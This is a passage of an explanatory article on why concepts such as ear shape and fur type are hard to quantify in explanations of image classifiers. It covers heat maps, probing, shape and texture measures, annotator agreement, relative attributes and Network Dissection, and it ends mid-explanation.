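# Why concepts such as ear shape and fur type are hard to quantify in explanations of neural networks

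## What would it mean to measure a concept inside a network?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a category, such as a breed of dog. A convolutional neural network (CNN) does this by applying learned filters across the picture in successive layers. Engineers give the network many labelled photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the filters until the network's answers mostly match the labels. Afterwards, the engineers can read every number in the network and still not know which visible features of a dog led to an answer. Interpretability research, also known as explainable AI, tries to find that out.

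People who explain how they recognise a dog talk about pointed ears or a curly coat. *Linking in Style* (Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube, 2024) hypothesises that classifiers also separate classes by abstract properties such as ear shape and fur type. The paper adds that these properties are easy for people to see but hard to quantify.

Such a property is usually called a "concept", meaning something visual that people can recognise and name. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) counts whole objects, parts such as a leg, materials, textures and colours as concepts. Pointed ears combine a part with an attribute of that part, which causes some trouble. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) lists among the known problems that "fluffy" and "ear" together do not necessarily give "fluffy ear", since the fluff may be on the tail. It also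 cites a narrower definition, under which a property is a concept only if it is important for the model's decision. That definition assumes what researchers still have to measure, so the broader one is more useful here.

### From a picture to a class score

Wehrheim and colleagues use the network ResNet-50 for their main results. He, Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2016) and trained it on ImageNet, a collection with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, many of them dog breeds.

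The network receives a picture as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer slides 64 small filters across it, each 7 by 7 pixels. At every position, a filter multiplies the pixel values beneath it by its own weights and adds up the products, so the result is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The results from each filter form a grid of numbers called a feature map. Later layers apply filters to the previous layer's maps, so they can detect combinations, such as edges that meet in a corner and, in still later layers, perhaps a corner with fur on it. The maps become coarser and more numerous through the network, and the last convolutional layer produces 2,048 maps of only 7 by 7 positions.

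The network then averages each map over its 49 positions. If $A_j(x,y)$ is the value of map $j$ at position $(x,y)$, the average is

$$r_j = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{x,y} A_j(x,y).$$

Each of these 2,048 coordinates is a unit, and its value for a given picture is its activation. Together, the activations form a pattern $r$, a point in what Wehrheim and colleagues call the representation space. Averaging discards position, so an ear pattern adds the same amount to $r_j$ wherever in the map it occurs.

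One step remains. For every category $c$ the network has a list of weights, one per unit, and computes a score

$$o_c = \sum_j w_{cj}\, r_j + b_c,$$

where $b_c$ is a constant. A function called softmax turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities that add up to one.

The labels in this procedure name only the category, not features such as ears. If a unit has high activations for pointed ears, that is because doing so helped to separate categories in training. One unit need not correspond to one concept, and the network may not have the concept at all. An explanation also holds only for one particular set of weights. PyTorch, a public software library, provides two sets of 25,557,032 weights for its *resnet50* network. One picks the right ImageNet category as its first choice in 76.13% of cases and the other in 80.858%, and the two may encode ear shape differently.

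### What a heat map shows

The most familiar way to explain a classifier's answer is to colour the picture. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, call heat maps the most prevalent kind of explanation that marks regions of the input. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes two versions. A saliency map takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, so that a pixel is bright if a small change to it would move the score a lot. Such maps are noisy. Grad-CAM, the other version, works on the coarse feature maps instead. It computes how sensitive the class score is to each map, averages this over the positions to get one importance weight $\alpha_j$ per map, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

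$$H(x,y) = \max\Big(0, \sum_j \alpha_j A_j(x,y)\Big).$$

In ResNet-50, the importance weight for the last convolutional layer is $w_{cj}/49$, since the network averages each map and multiplies the average by $w_{cj}$. Suppose one map has high values for pointed outlines, another for pink skin and a third for short fur, and a cat's ear has all of these. The three contributions land in the same cell and the formula adds them. The resulting heatmap has 49 numbers, one for each block of about 32 by 32 pixels, and it is impossible to recover from them which property of the ear produced a high value.

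*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) includes a heat map for a picture of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker. The map highlights the head, above all the black eye and a red stripe, but doesn't show whether the colour or the shape of these parts mattered, or how much they mattered compared with the feathers. Nearly all the paper's example maps for birds highlight the head or upper body, whatever the species. Splitting the relevance by feature map showed that the largest contribution for this picture came from a dotted texture on the bird's torso.

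Heat maps are also poor at showing the direction of an effect. A bright ear in a saliency map shows that changing the ear would alter the score, but not whether a more pointed ear would raise or lower it. Some methods do distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, and *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) cites this as an advantage of one of them, layer-wise relevance propagation. But the sign applies to a region of the picture, and a region can support "cat" because it is pointed, pink or furry. A review of medical applications, *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021), adds that the maps for several classes may be the same, and that a map may highlight the correct area even when the prediction is wrong.

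Heat maps are still useful. Heat on the grass behind a dog, for example, can alert a user that the network may be relying on the background. But measuring ear shape requires more than knowing where the evidence is.

### Content, encoding and dependence

The question "How much pointed ear is there?" can refer to the picture, the activations or the decision. The answers can differ a great deal, even for a classifier with only two outputs, cat and dog.

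**Content** is how pointed the ears in the picture are, which doesn't depend on any network. A person could estimate it, or a program could compute it from the outline of the ear, given an agreed definition of "pointed".

**Encoding** is how well the activations carry information about the concept. The standard test is a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the activations. If it succeeds on new pictures, the activations contain the information. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), an early work on the method, cites a theorem of information theory that no layer can contain more information about the input than the layer before it. By that standard, the raw pixels encode pointed ears at least as well as any later layer. Yet the paper found that simple linear classifiers predict the categories better from deeper layers. A probe therefore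 measures how accessible the information is to a probe of that kind, and a more powerful probe may give a different figure.

**Dependence** is how far the answer would change if the ears were different and everything else stayed the same.

An invented example shows that a network can encode a concept without using it to classify images. In networks A and B, the activation of one unit equals the pointedness $p$ of the ears and the activation of another equals the length $s$ of the snout, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The networks differ only in their last layer. The cat score minus the dog score is $1 - 2s$ for A and $3p - 2s - 1$ for B, and a positive difference means "cat".

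| Picture | Pointedness | Snout length | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.9 | 0.2 | +0.6 (cat) | +1.3 (cat) |
| Spaniel | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.6 (dog) | −2.3 (dog) |
| Husky | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.6 (dog) | +0.1 (cat) |

The content is the same for both networks because the pictures are the same. The encoding is also the same, and it is perfect, since a probe can read pointedness directly from the first unit. The networks differ only in dependence. If the husky's pointedness drops from 0.9 to 0.1 and its snout stays the same, A's result does not change, while B's falls from +0.1 to −2.3, which lowers the probability of "cat" from about 52% to 9%. A test set of ordinary cats and spaniels would not reveal this difference. Both networks would classify every picture correctly, and in both the cat score would rise with pointedness, because pointed ears and short snouts go together in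 such a set.

The same holds for 2,048 units. If $d$ is the difference between the final weights for "cat" and those for "dog", a change $\Delta r$ in the activations shifts the score difference by $d \cdot \Delta r$, so any change at right angles to $d$ has no effect on it. With 2,048 dimensions, there are 2,047 independent directions at right angles to $d$. A probe might find a concept along any of them, even though the decision between "cat" and "dog" would not depend on it.

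This algebra doesn't show how often trained networks behave like A. Experiments suggest that trained networks do have a gap between what probes can read and what influences the output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied networks that count objects in pictures. They transplanted activations from one picture's computation into another's to see whether the output changed, and separately trained probes to read the count. In the middle layers, the objects' activations strongly influenced the output, although the probes read the count from them only weakly. In the final layer, the probes read the count well, but activations at the same positions had no influence. The models were vision transformers rather than CNNs, and the concept was a count rather than an ear shape, so the result shows that the dissociation occurs in image models but not how large it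 is for ears in ResNet-50.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a more extreme case from a model that handles both text and images. The direction that most affected the model's behaviour had an accuracy of only 0.540 at identifying which of two tasks the model was doing, where chance is 0.5. Random directions averaged 0.825. Similarly, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object.

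High activation is also an unreliable sign that a prediction depends on a feature. Achtibat and colleagues found that the images that activate a feature map most are not always the ones where it matters most for the prediction. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) therefore analyse how much hidden units in image classifiers contribute to the output, and report causal processes that activations alone do not reveal.

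Measuring dependence requires changing something and observing the result. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, did this for facial attributes, using 40 classifiers that differ only in the weights of their last layer, as A and B do. They took a photograph that one classifier had marked positive for, say, "pointy nose" and altered it step by step, using a separate network that encodes and redraws faces, until that classifier's output had dropped by 0.6 or began to rise again. Then they fed the altered face to the other classifiers and divided the change in each one's output by the change in the first's. A ratio near 1 means that the two classifiers share features, a ratio near 0 means that they do not, and a ratio near −1 means that what lowers one raises the other.

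The labels "male" and "big nose" correlate strongly in the training data, as do the corresponding predictions, yet the ratio was low. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" correlate weakly in the data, but their ratio was high. So the correlation between two outputs did not reliably show whether they shared features. As a check, 0.3 times the "arched eyebrows" output was added to a "smiling" classifier, and in one example the ratio between the two rose from 0.01 to 0.97. The method is limited for concepts such as ear shape because it measures a concept by another classifier's output, and that classifier may rely on something other than what its name suggests.

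It also matters whether we change the network or the image. Setting one unit to a new value tests how the output depends on that unit. Redrawing a dog with drooping ears tests how the output depends on ear shape, but the new drawing will change many activations at once, perhaps including some that have more to do with the outline of the head.

### Why looking is not enough

One way to look for a concept is to change a unit's activation, turn the result back into a picture with an image generator (a network that produces pictures from lists of numbers), and inspect the picture. Wehrheim and colleagues, who use an image generator, call visual inspection inherently subjective. Achtibat and colleagues similarly say that their own labels, such as "red spot" and "black eyes", rest on their subjective understanding of the example images.

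The way an explanation looks can also influence its readers. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw saliency maps mentioned legs, tail, belly and outline much more often as reasons for a classification, while those who saw no maps more often mentioned colour and background. A coloured patch over an ear can lead people to name the ear and overlook fur colour, which has no single place in the picture.

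The number of comparisons is also a problem. Wehrheim and colleagues alter each of the 2,048 units in turn on 100 example images per class, which gives 204,800 comparisons for a single breed. At five seconds each, one person would need about 284 hours. Testing combinations would take far longer, since there are over two million pairs of units. A program can make that many comparisons, provided someone first gives it a concept measure, which is a number computed from the image that represents how pointed an ear is or how curly a coat is.

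## Why do ear shape and fur type resist measurement?

Programs have computed shape and texture from pictures for decades, and their standard formulas can be applied to an ear or a coat. Wehrheim and colleagues take a similar approach, computing area, luminance, entropy, eccentricity and angle for each of nine labelled parts. None of the resulting 45 measures per image is "ear shape" or "fur type".

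### An ear as an ellipse

The shape formulas start from a segmentation mask, which labels every pixel by the part it belongs to. An ear's area is the number $N$ of pixels labelled "ear". For its shape, a program finds the average position $(\bar x, \bar y)$ of these pixels and then measures how widely they spread around it:

$$\mu_{xx} = \frac{1}{N}\sum (x-\bar x)^2,\qquad \mu_{yy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum (y-\bar y)^2,\qquad \mu_{xy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum (x-\bar x)(y-\bar y).$$

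These three numbers are the ear's second moments. From them the program works out the direction in which the pixels spread most, the variance $\lambda_1$ along that direction and the variance $\lambda_2$ at right angles to it. A filled ellipse with semi-axes $a$ and $b$ (half its length and half its width) has variances $a^2/4$ and $b^2/4$. So exactly one ellipse has the same centre and second moments as the ear, with $a = 2\sqrt{\lambda_1}$ and $b = 2\sqrt{\lambda_2}$. Its eccentricity $e$ and the angle $\theta$ of its long axis follow from

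$$e = \sqrt{1-\frac{b^2}{a^2}},\qquad \tan 2\theta = \frac{2\mu_{xy}}{\mu_{xx}-\mu_{yy}}.$$

Eccentricity is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 as the ellipse gets narrower.

A flat, elliptical ear that faces the camera and has semi-axes of 30 and 15 pixels has an area of $\pi \cdot 30 \cdot 15 \approx 1{,}414$ pixels and an eccentricity of $\sqrt{1-0.25} \approx 0.87$. If the dog turns its head by 45°, the ear looks narrower by a factor of $\cos 45° \approx 0.71$. The shorter semi-axis $b$ drops to 10.6 pixels, the area drops to 1,000 pixels and the eccentricity rises to 0.94, although the ear itself hasn't changed. A dog with narrower ears that looked straight at the camera would produce the same area and eccentricity. So if changing some unit made a generated dog turn its head, the measurements would change as if its ears had become smaller and more slender.

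A pointed ear can also have the same area and eccentricity as a rounded one. An isosceles triangle with height $h$ and base $w$ has a variance of $h^2/18$ along its height and $w^2/24$ along its base. With a height of 70 pixels and a base of 40.4 pixels, it matches the original ellipse in both area and eccentricity.

| Ear | Area in pixels | Eccentricity |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded, facing the camera | 1,414 | 0.87 |
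| The same ear, head turned by 45° | 1,000 | 0.94 |
| Triangular, facing the camera | 1,414 | 0.87 |

An ellipse has no top or bottom, so its angle repeats after 180°, and an ear that stands straight up gets the same angle as one that hangs straight down. Yet someone comparing a German shepherd with a beagle would probably mention first that one has upright ears and the other has hanging ears. The angle is also measured from the edge of the picture, so it changes when the dog tilts its head.

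Eccentricity is also an uneven scale. Reducing an ellipse's width by a tenth of its length raises its eccentricity from 0 to 0.44 if it starts as a circle, but only from 0.87 to 0.92 if it starts half as wide as it is long. An average change in eccentricity over many pictures therefore gives more weight to dogs with round ears.

Better formulas exist for some of these problems. A program could divide the ear's area by the area of its fitted ellipse. This ratio is 1 for an elliptical ear and about 0.83 for a triangular one, and it stays the same when the head turns because both areas shrink by the same factor. But it falls below 1 for any outline that isn't an ellipse, including a round ear with a notch or a ragged fringe. A program could instead measure the angle at the tip, but every real tip is rounded up close, so somebody would have to decide how many pixels count as the tip.

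### Fur in numbers

Luminance is the average brightness of a part's pixels, usually a weighted sum of red, green and blue in which green counts most. It separates light coats from dark ones but has nothing to do with curls. Entropy comes closer. If $p_k$ is the share of pixels with brightness level $k$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

Wehrheim and colleagues use entropy as a measure of smoothness. A patch of uniform grey has an entropy of 0, and a patch in which many grey levels are equally common has high entropy. However, the formula depends only on how many pixels have each level, not on where they are, so shuffling all the pixels of a poodle's coat would not change its entropy.

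In 1973, Robert Haralick and colleagues proposed texture measures that take position into account. A program counts how often a pixel of level $i$ lies next to one of level $j$ and divides by the number of neighbouring pairs, which gives a table of shares $P(i,j)$. One of the measures, contrast, is

$$\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2 P(i,j),$$

or simply the average squared difference between neighbours.

The pixel rows 0101 and 0011, where 0 is black and 1 is white, both have an entropy of 1 bit because half of the pixels in each are white. Contrast is 1 for 0101, where all three neighbouring pairs differ, and 1/3 for 0011, where only the middle pair does. Contrast can therefore distinguish a fine pattern from a coarse one even when their entropy is the same.

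The measurement also depends on how large the dog appears in the picture. If the photographer steps back until each pair of neighbouring pixels merges into one pixel of their average brightness, the fine pattern becomes uniform grey, while the coarse one becomes a black pixel next to a white one. This reverses the order of the two measurements.

| Pixel row | Entropy | Contrast | Contrast at half the size |
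|---|---|---|---|
| 0101 | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| 0011 | 1 bit | 1/3 | 1 |

Light and focus also affect the measurements. Halving the brightness halves the differences between neighbouring pixels and cuts the contrast to a quarter. It can also lower the entropy by up to 1 bit, because a picture with 256 brightness levels loses half of them. Light from the side puts a shadow behind every curl, whereas a flash next to the lens makes the coat look flat. A slight blur that replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours turns a long row of 0101... into alternating values of 2/3 and 1/3, and the contrast drops from 1 to 1/9. A program can scale each dog to the same size and each coat to the same average brightness, but it cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded.

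Even in perfect light, the formulas don't separate a coat's texture from its colour. A Dalmatian has a short, smooth coat, but its black spots give it a higher entropy than an evenly lit white poodle, so using entropy to measure smoothness would wrongly rank the poodle as smoother.

Curliness is harder to mask than an ear because it is a pattern in how hairs lie across a region and has no edge to follow. A mask can mark the body or the legs, but a spaniel has long, wavy hair on its ears and legs and flatter hair on its back, so the value for "fur" depends on which parts the mask includes. Individual hairs are also too fine for the classifier's input image to show. If a dog 60 centimetres long spans 150 pixels of a 224-pixel-wide image, each pixel covers 4 millimetres, which is enough for dozens of hairs side by side. The image shows the coat's structure only through the shading of its locks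 and curls, which varies with the light.

### One word for several scales

More formulas could be added, but there is no standard to check them against. A thermometer maker can check that a thermometer reads 0°C in melting ice, but there is no reference ear with an agreed degree of pointedness.

Ear shape is hard to measure partly because ears vary separately in length, width, sharpness of the tip and droop. A French bulldog's ears stand upright but have round tips, while a fox terrier's are V-shaped but fold forward, so which dog has the more pointed ears depends on whether "pointed" means upright or sharp-tipped.

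Suppose we score each ear from 0 to 1 for how sharp its tip is and how upright it stands. The terrier gets 0.9 for sharpness and 0.4 for uprightness, and the bulldog gets 0.5 and 0.9. If sharpness has a weight of 0.7 and uprightness 0.3, the terrier scores higher, 0.75 to 0.62. If we swap the weights, the bulldog scores higher, 0.78 to 0.55. Measuring the tips more carefully wouldn't settle which ear should rank higher, because that depends on the weights, and ordinary English doesn't specify them. "Fur type" has the same problem, since it can refer to length, curl, coarseness, thickness or colour.

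Even if everybody agreed to look only at the tip, "pointed" would still be vague. An ear whose sides meet at 40° is pointed and one whose sides meet at 120° is not, but there is no particular degree at which ears stop being pointed. A researcher who needs a yes-or-no label has to choose a cutoff. If the ears in a collection are spread evenly between 40° and 120°, moving the cutoff from 70° to 90° changes the label of a quarter of them. Any score for how well a network detects pointed ears would change as well, even though the network and the pictures stayed the same.

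### How far do annotators agree?

Researchers often avoid formulas and ask people to label the pictures instead. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011), or CUB, is the best-known collection of this kind and contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk labelled each bird using 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, most of which describe the colour, pattern or shape of a particular body part. Belly colour, for example, has 15 options. Wah and colleagues warn that these labels contain more errors and more subjective judgement than the species names do.

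Five workers clicked on the position of each body part in a picture, and the collection records the median. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) points out that each attribute label, by contrast, came from a single worker who was not an expert on birds, and that one worker might call a belly red where another would call it rufous, a reddish brown. The paper therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings. Many later projects adopted these labels, which cover 112 of the original 312 attributes.

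In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the label for the species with the label for the individual picture and found that they matched in only about 82% of cases. Among the labels the worker was certain of, about 55% of the total, the figure rose only to 84%. Agreement was clearly lower for fine details of shape and for tails than for overall colour or size.

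Some of the mismatch reflects real differences between what a picture shows and its species label. A leg may be out of sight, or a female may differ from the males that make up most of the pictures. In nearly two thirds of the conflicts, the worker marked an attribute as present and the species label marked it as absent. But workers also made mistakes, such as describing tails in pictures that showed only a head. The 82% figure compares one worker's label with a vote, so it doesn't measure how often two people looking at the same bird would agree. Measuring that would require CUB to have attribute labels from several workers for each picture.

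Percentages of this kind also look better than they are, because most attributes are absent from most birds. Suppose that both sets of labels marked an attribute as present in 20% of cases, entirely at random. They would still agree 68% of the time ($0.2^2 + 0.8^2$). A common correction, Cohen's kappa, subtracts this chance agreement $p_e$ from the observed agreement $p_o$ and divides by the most that was possible beyond chance:

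$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

With these invented shares, 82% agreement would amount to a kappa of only 0.44.

People can express some of their doubt if the annotation form lets them. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) had 89 people describe two CUB birds each. For each of the 28 attribute groups, participants selected the options they considered plausible and dragged bars to show how likely each was. In the paper's example, a beak is certainly not rounded but may be either "dagger-like" or "pointed", and an annotator might give these 70% and 30%. The annotator is unsure where the meaning of one word ends and the other begins, even if the beak is in plain view.

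The percentages were not always reliable. On average, people rated likely options too high and unlikely ones too low, and a few annotators were far off. Their answers were judged against the average CUB label for the species, which is itself imperfect, and about half of the pictures were probably harder than usual because classifiers had got them wrong.

Even one person may label the same image differently at different times. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), people graded camera frames by visibility, using classes such as "cloudy", "obscured", "clear" and "perfect". The median kappa between pairs of people was 0.31. The annotator whose labels served as the reference graded 232 frames in May 2025 and again in August, and changed 54% of the exact labels. Yet of the frames that received a visibility class both times, 94% stayed within one class of the original grade.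 This annotator judged fairly consistently which frames were clearer, but remembered poorly where one class ended and the next began. Ear shape is a different property, but its labels may shift in the same way.

### Features without a name

Even with better labels, a network's internal categories may not match English words. Gu and Tresp (2020), in *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks*, looked for this mismatch in VGG16, an older CNN. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, they recorded which units in a late layer were active and averaged these patterns into one vector. Then they raised the single unit most often active for a category to one and a half times the layer's highest activation. On average, the category's probability rose by about one millionth. When they instead kept only the units most strongly tied to the category, it rose by about 0.19.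 So the information about a category was spread over many units, and no single unit could be labelled with that category.

Gu and Tresp also computed vectors for 47 textures, 10 materials and 11 colours from separate collections of labelled pictures, and used them to search ImageNet. The texture and material vectors retrieved suitable pictures, but the colour vectors from this layer did not. This may be partly because the method recorded whether a unit was active but not how strongly.

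Training a network to output named attributes doesn't guarantee that each output depends on the feature it is named after. Saralajew and colleagues built a model with one output per bird attribute, and each output depended on a patch of only 33 by 33 pixels so that they could see where the evidence came from. They trained it on attribute labels assigned by species. Among attributes that were present and that the model detected, the strongest patch lay within about 34 pixels of the right spot in 80% of cases for the head, 18% for the body and 1% for the tail. The model relied mostly on heads because the head identifies the species, and the species determines the label. With labels for individual pictures, the figure rose to 46% for the body but only 8% for the tail. An output called "tail shape" may therefore be right most of the time while depending little on the tail.

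Saralajew and colleagues note that a program could get every species-level label right without examining any beak or tail. It would only have to recognise the species and look up its attributes in a table. Similarly, if all the Chihuahuas in a training set have the label "pointed ears", a network can get that label right for them by recognising the breed.

### Narrow definitions that work

Ears and coats can still be measured. Veterinarians routinely score cats' ears, and their scores agree fairly well. The Feline Grimace Scale estimates acute pain by scoring five features of a cat's face from 0 to 2: ears, eyes, muzzle, whiskers and head position. Ears that face forward score 0, ears pulled slightly apart score 1, and ears flattened and rotated outwards score 2.

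The usual measure of agreement for such scores is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the animals rather than from differences between raters or random error. An ICC of 1 means all raters give identical scores. *Facial expressions of pain in cats*, the study that developed the scale, reports an ICC for the ears of 0.87 when a single rater did the scoring and 0.85 when the raters repeated the exercise. *Inter-Rater Reliability of the Feline Grimace Scale in Cats Undergoing Dental Extractions* found less agreement in 60 pictures of cats with diseased mouths.

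| Feature | ICC in the original study, first round | ICC in dental patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ears | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Eyes | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Muzzle | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Whiskers | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Head position | 0.90 | 0.74 |

Averaging several raters' scores makes the result more reliable, because their errors partly cancel out. In the dental patients, it raised the ICC for the ears from 0.68 to 0.89.

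Raters don't need to be specialists to agree about a cat's ears. *Agreement and reliability of the Feline Grimace Scale* compared cat owners, veterinary students, nurses and veterinarians, with five raters in each group. For the ears, all four groups had an ICC between 0.75 and 0.9, which is good by the study's criteria. For the whiskers, the owners' ICC was below 0.5, which is poor. So the same people, given the same kind of instructions, can agree about one visible feature and disagree about another. Ears are large and have a clear outline, and the scale has only three positions for them.

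A written scale does not always produce agreement, though. According to the review *How facial expressions reveal acute pain in domestic animals*, one study of a similar scale for horses found an ICC of 0.86 for the total score in animals with colic, while another found 0.27 in animals with dental pain. The review suggests that untrained observers have trouble telling "absent" from "moderately present", and that fuller descriptions might help. Using three grades reduces vagueness, but observers still have to judge where the two boundaries between them lie.

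The cat scale works because it covers only ear position, in one species, and ignores the rest of ear shape. A Siamese and a Persian in no pain both score 0, although their ears look quite different. The scale is also too coarse to capture the small changes that one unit in a network may cause. For dog breeds, someone would have to write a new scale, with separate descriptions for the tip, droop and so on, and test whether raters agree on each.

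Geneticists have done something similar for coats. Instead of asking what type of fur a dog has, they ask whether the hair is long or short, whether it is curly or straight, and whether the dog has "furnishings", the moustache and bushy eyebrows of a schnauzer. *The bald and the beautiful* relates furnishings to the wire-haired coat of many otherwise short-haired breeds, which it describes as coarse, bent outer hairs that stick out from the body. The three questions have two answers each, which gives eight possible coats.

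This division has a genetic basis, because each answer depends largely on a different gene. *Canine Morphology* links length to *FGF5*, curl to *KRT71*, and wire hair and furnishings to *RSPO2*. The evidence for *RSPO2* came from comparing 903 dogs of 80 breeds at about 41,000 points in their DNA, then checking the result within a single breed by comparing dachshunds with and without furnishings. Unlike the photographs, a DNA test therefore provides a standard that does not depend on anyone's opinion of how the dog looks.

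Genetic tests are an imperfect measure of fur type. *Towards Forensic DNA Phenotyping for Predicting Visible Traits in Dogs* found that the coats of all ten dogs it examined matched their genes, but notes that a dog with only one copy of the curly variant has a coat that is at least wavy, so there is still something between straight and curly. *Discovery of Four New FGF5 Variants Causing Long Hair in the Dog* began with Tibetan mastiffs whose hair length did not match the predictions of tests for the five known variants, because the tests were incomplete. *Beyond Appearances*, a study of the Sicilian mastiff, reports that other genes influencing the coat are still poorly understood.

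According to *True Colors*, how a dog carries its ears very likely depends on many genetic variants, although a marker on chromosome 10 separates upright from drooping ears in some cases. There is no short list of genes that would divide "ear shape" into a few clear questions.

Genes don't directly help explain a classifier either, because ImageNet's photographs come without DNA samples and a dog drawn by an image generator has no DNA. A groomer can also make a long-haired dog short-haired, and a photograph shows only the result. But the geneticists' questions are useful, because an annotator can label fur as curly or straight and, separately, as long or short. Two measures that each follow one of these labels would be easier to interpret than a single measure of "fur type".

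### Ranking instead of grading

A study of how one unit changes a coat needs to measure degrees, which yes-or-no questions don't capture. Parikh and Grauman (2011), in *Relative Attributes*, proposed getting degrees from comparisons. They argue that it is hard to agree on how strongly a man in a photograph is smiling, but much easier to agree on whether he is smiling more than the woman in the next one. The visibility grades fit this argument, since the annotator changed the exact labels but kept the rough order of the frames.

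The method describes each picture $i$ with a list of numbers $x_i$. Parikh and Grauman used 512 numbers for the general layout of the picture and, for faces, added a summary of its colours. People then compare pairs of pictures. The program searches for weights $w$ that make the score $w \cdot x_i$ higher than $w \cdot x_j$ whenever people said picture $i$ shows more of the attribute, and make the two scores about equal when people saw no difference.

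Usually no set of weights satisfies every judgement, so the program minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\Big(\sum \xi_{ij}^2 + \sum \gamma_{ij}^2\Big)$$

under the conditions

$$w\cdot(x_i-x_j) \ge 1-\xi_{ij}\quad\text{if } i \text{ shows more than } j,$$
$$|w\cdot(x_i-x_j)| \le \gamma_{ij}\quad\text{if they are about equal.}$$

Here the non-negative variables $\xi_{ij}$ and $\gamma_{ij}$ measure how much a solution violates a judgement, and $C$ sets the penalty for violations. The first term keeps the weights small, which widens the gaps between adjacent pictures in the ranking.

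Whether the terrier or the bulldog ranked as having more pointed ears depended on how much weight went to a sharp tip ($w_1$) and how much to an upright ear ($w_2$). If people say that the terrier's ears are more pointed, then $0.9w_1 + 0.4w_2 > 0.5w_1 + 0.9w_2$, so $w_1$ must be more than 1.25 times $w_2$. Each further comparison narrows the range of possible weights, and people don't have to state the weights or even be aware of them.

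The score from a classifier trained on yes-or-no labels can be an unreliable measure of degree, because training only requires the classifier to separate the positive examples from the negative ones. The order within each group is largely left to chance. Parikh and Grauman tested both approaches on pairs of new pictures, where guessing would get the order right half the time. Their ranking function was right for 89% of pairs of outdoor scenes and 82% of pairs of faces, compared with 80% and 67% for classifier scores.

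In another test, 18 people read an automatic description and tried to pick the matching picture out of three. Their first choice was correct 48% of the time with descriptions such as "smiling more than this person and less than that one", but only 34% of the time with yes-or-no descriptions, which is hardly better than chance.

A major limitation of these results is that the "correct" order of the pictures came from a single colleague, who ranked eight kinds of scene and eight celebrities. The program then applied the ranking to every picture. Because the colleague had ranked Scarlett Johansson as smiling more than Jared Leto, every picture of her counted as showing a bigger smile than every picture of him. This is reasonable for a pointed nose but often false for a smile, and the test could not detect such errors because its answers came from the same ranking. The majority vote on crows'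 wings had the same problem, since it applied one label to a whole species. The 82% therefore does not measure agreement with several independent judges. The paper also did not test its expectation that people are more consistent when comparing than when grading.

The number of comparisons is another limit. A hundred photographs make 4,950 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500. Liang and Grauman, in *Beyond Comparing Image Pairs*, call labeling them all by hand intractable and propose letting the program choose the comparisons it would learn most from.

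Comparison also doesn't remove a word's ambiguity. If one annotator judges "more pointed" by the tip and another by how upright the ear is, their combined answers may form a cycle, with the first dog ahead of the second, the second ahead of the third, and the third ahead of the first. The program will find a compromise, but it may not match anyone's idea of a pointed ear. Comparing tip and droop separately would avoid this.

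Finally, scores based on a ranking have no natural unit of measurement. People supplied only the order, so a step from 0.2 to 0.4 need not look as large as a step from 0.6 to 0.8. The scores can show whether changing a unit in the network made the ears more pointed, but not whether it made them twice as pointed.

The numbers $x_i$ can also be a network's activations rather than direct descriptions of the picture. The weights $w$ then define a direction in the network's activation space, called a concept vector, which researchers can fit to comparisons, yes-or-no labels or measurements such as eccentricity.

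## Can labelled images show how strongly a network represents a concept?

Researchers can test whether a network represents ears by showing it pictures in which people have marked the ears and comparing the marks with the network's activations. They call this collection of pictures a probe dataset. The earliest methods need an outline of the concept in each picture, later ones need only a set of example pictures, and one method needs a number for every picture.

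### Feature maps and outlines

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared single feature maps with outlines of labelled concepts in images. Its dataset, Broden, combines several labelled collections and covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark the concept pixel by pixel, but texture and scene labels apply to the whole image.

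The program first runs all the pictures through the network and records each feature map $A_k$. It then finds the threshold that only 0.5% of the map's values exceed, counting every position in every picture. Next, it enlarges the map to the size of the picture and keeps the pixels above the threshold, which form a region $M_k(x)$. Finally, it compares this region with the region $L_c(x)$ that people labelled with concept $c$. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined area, with both totals taken over many pictures:

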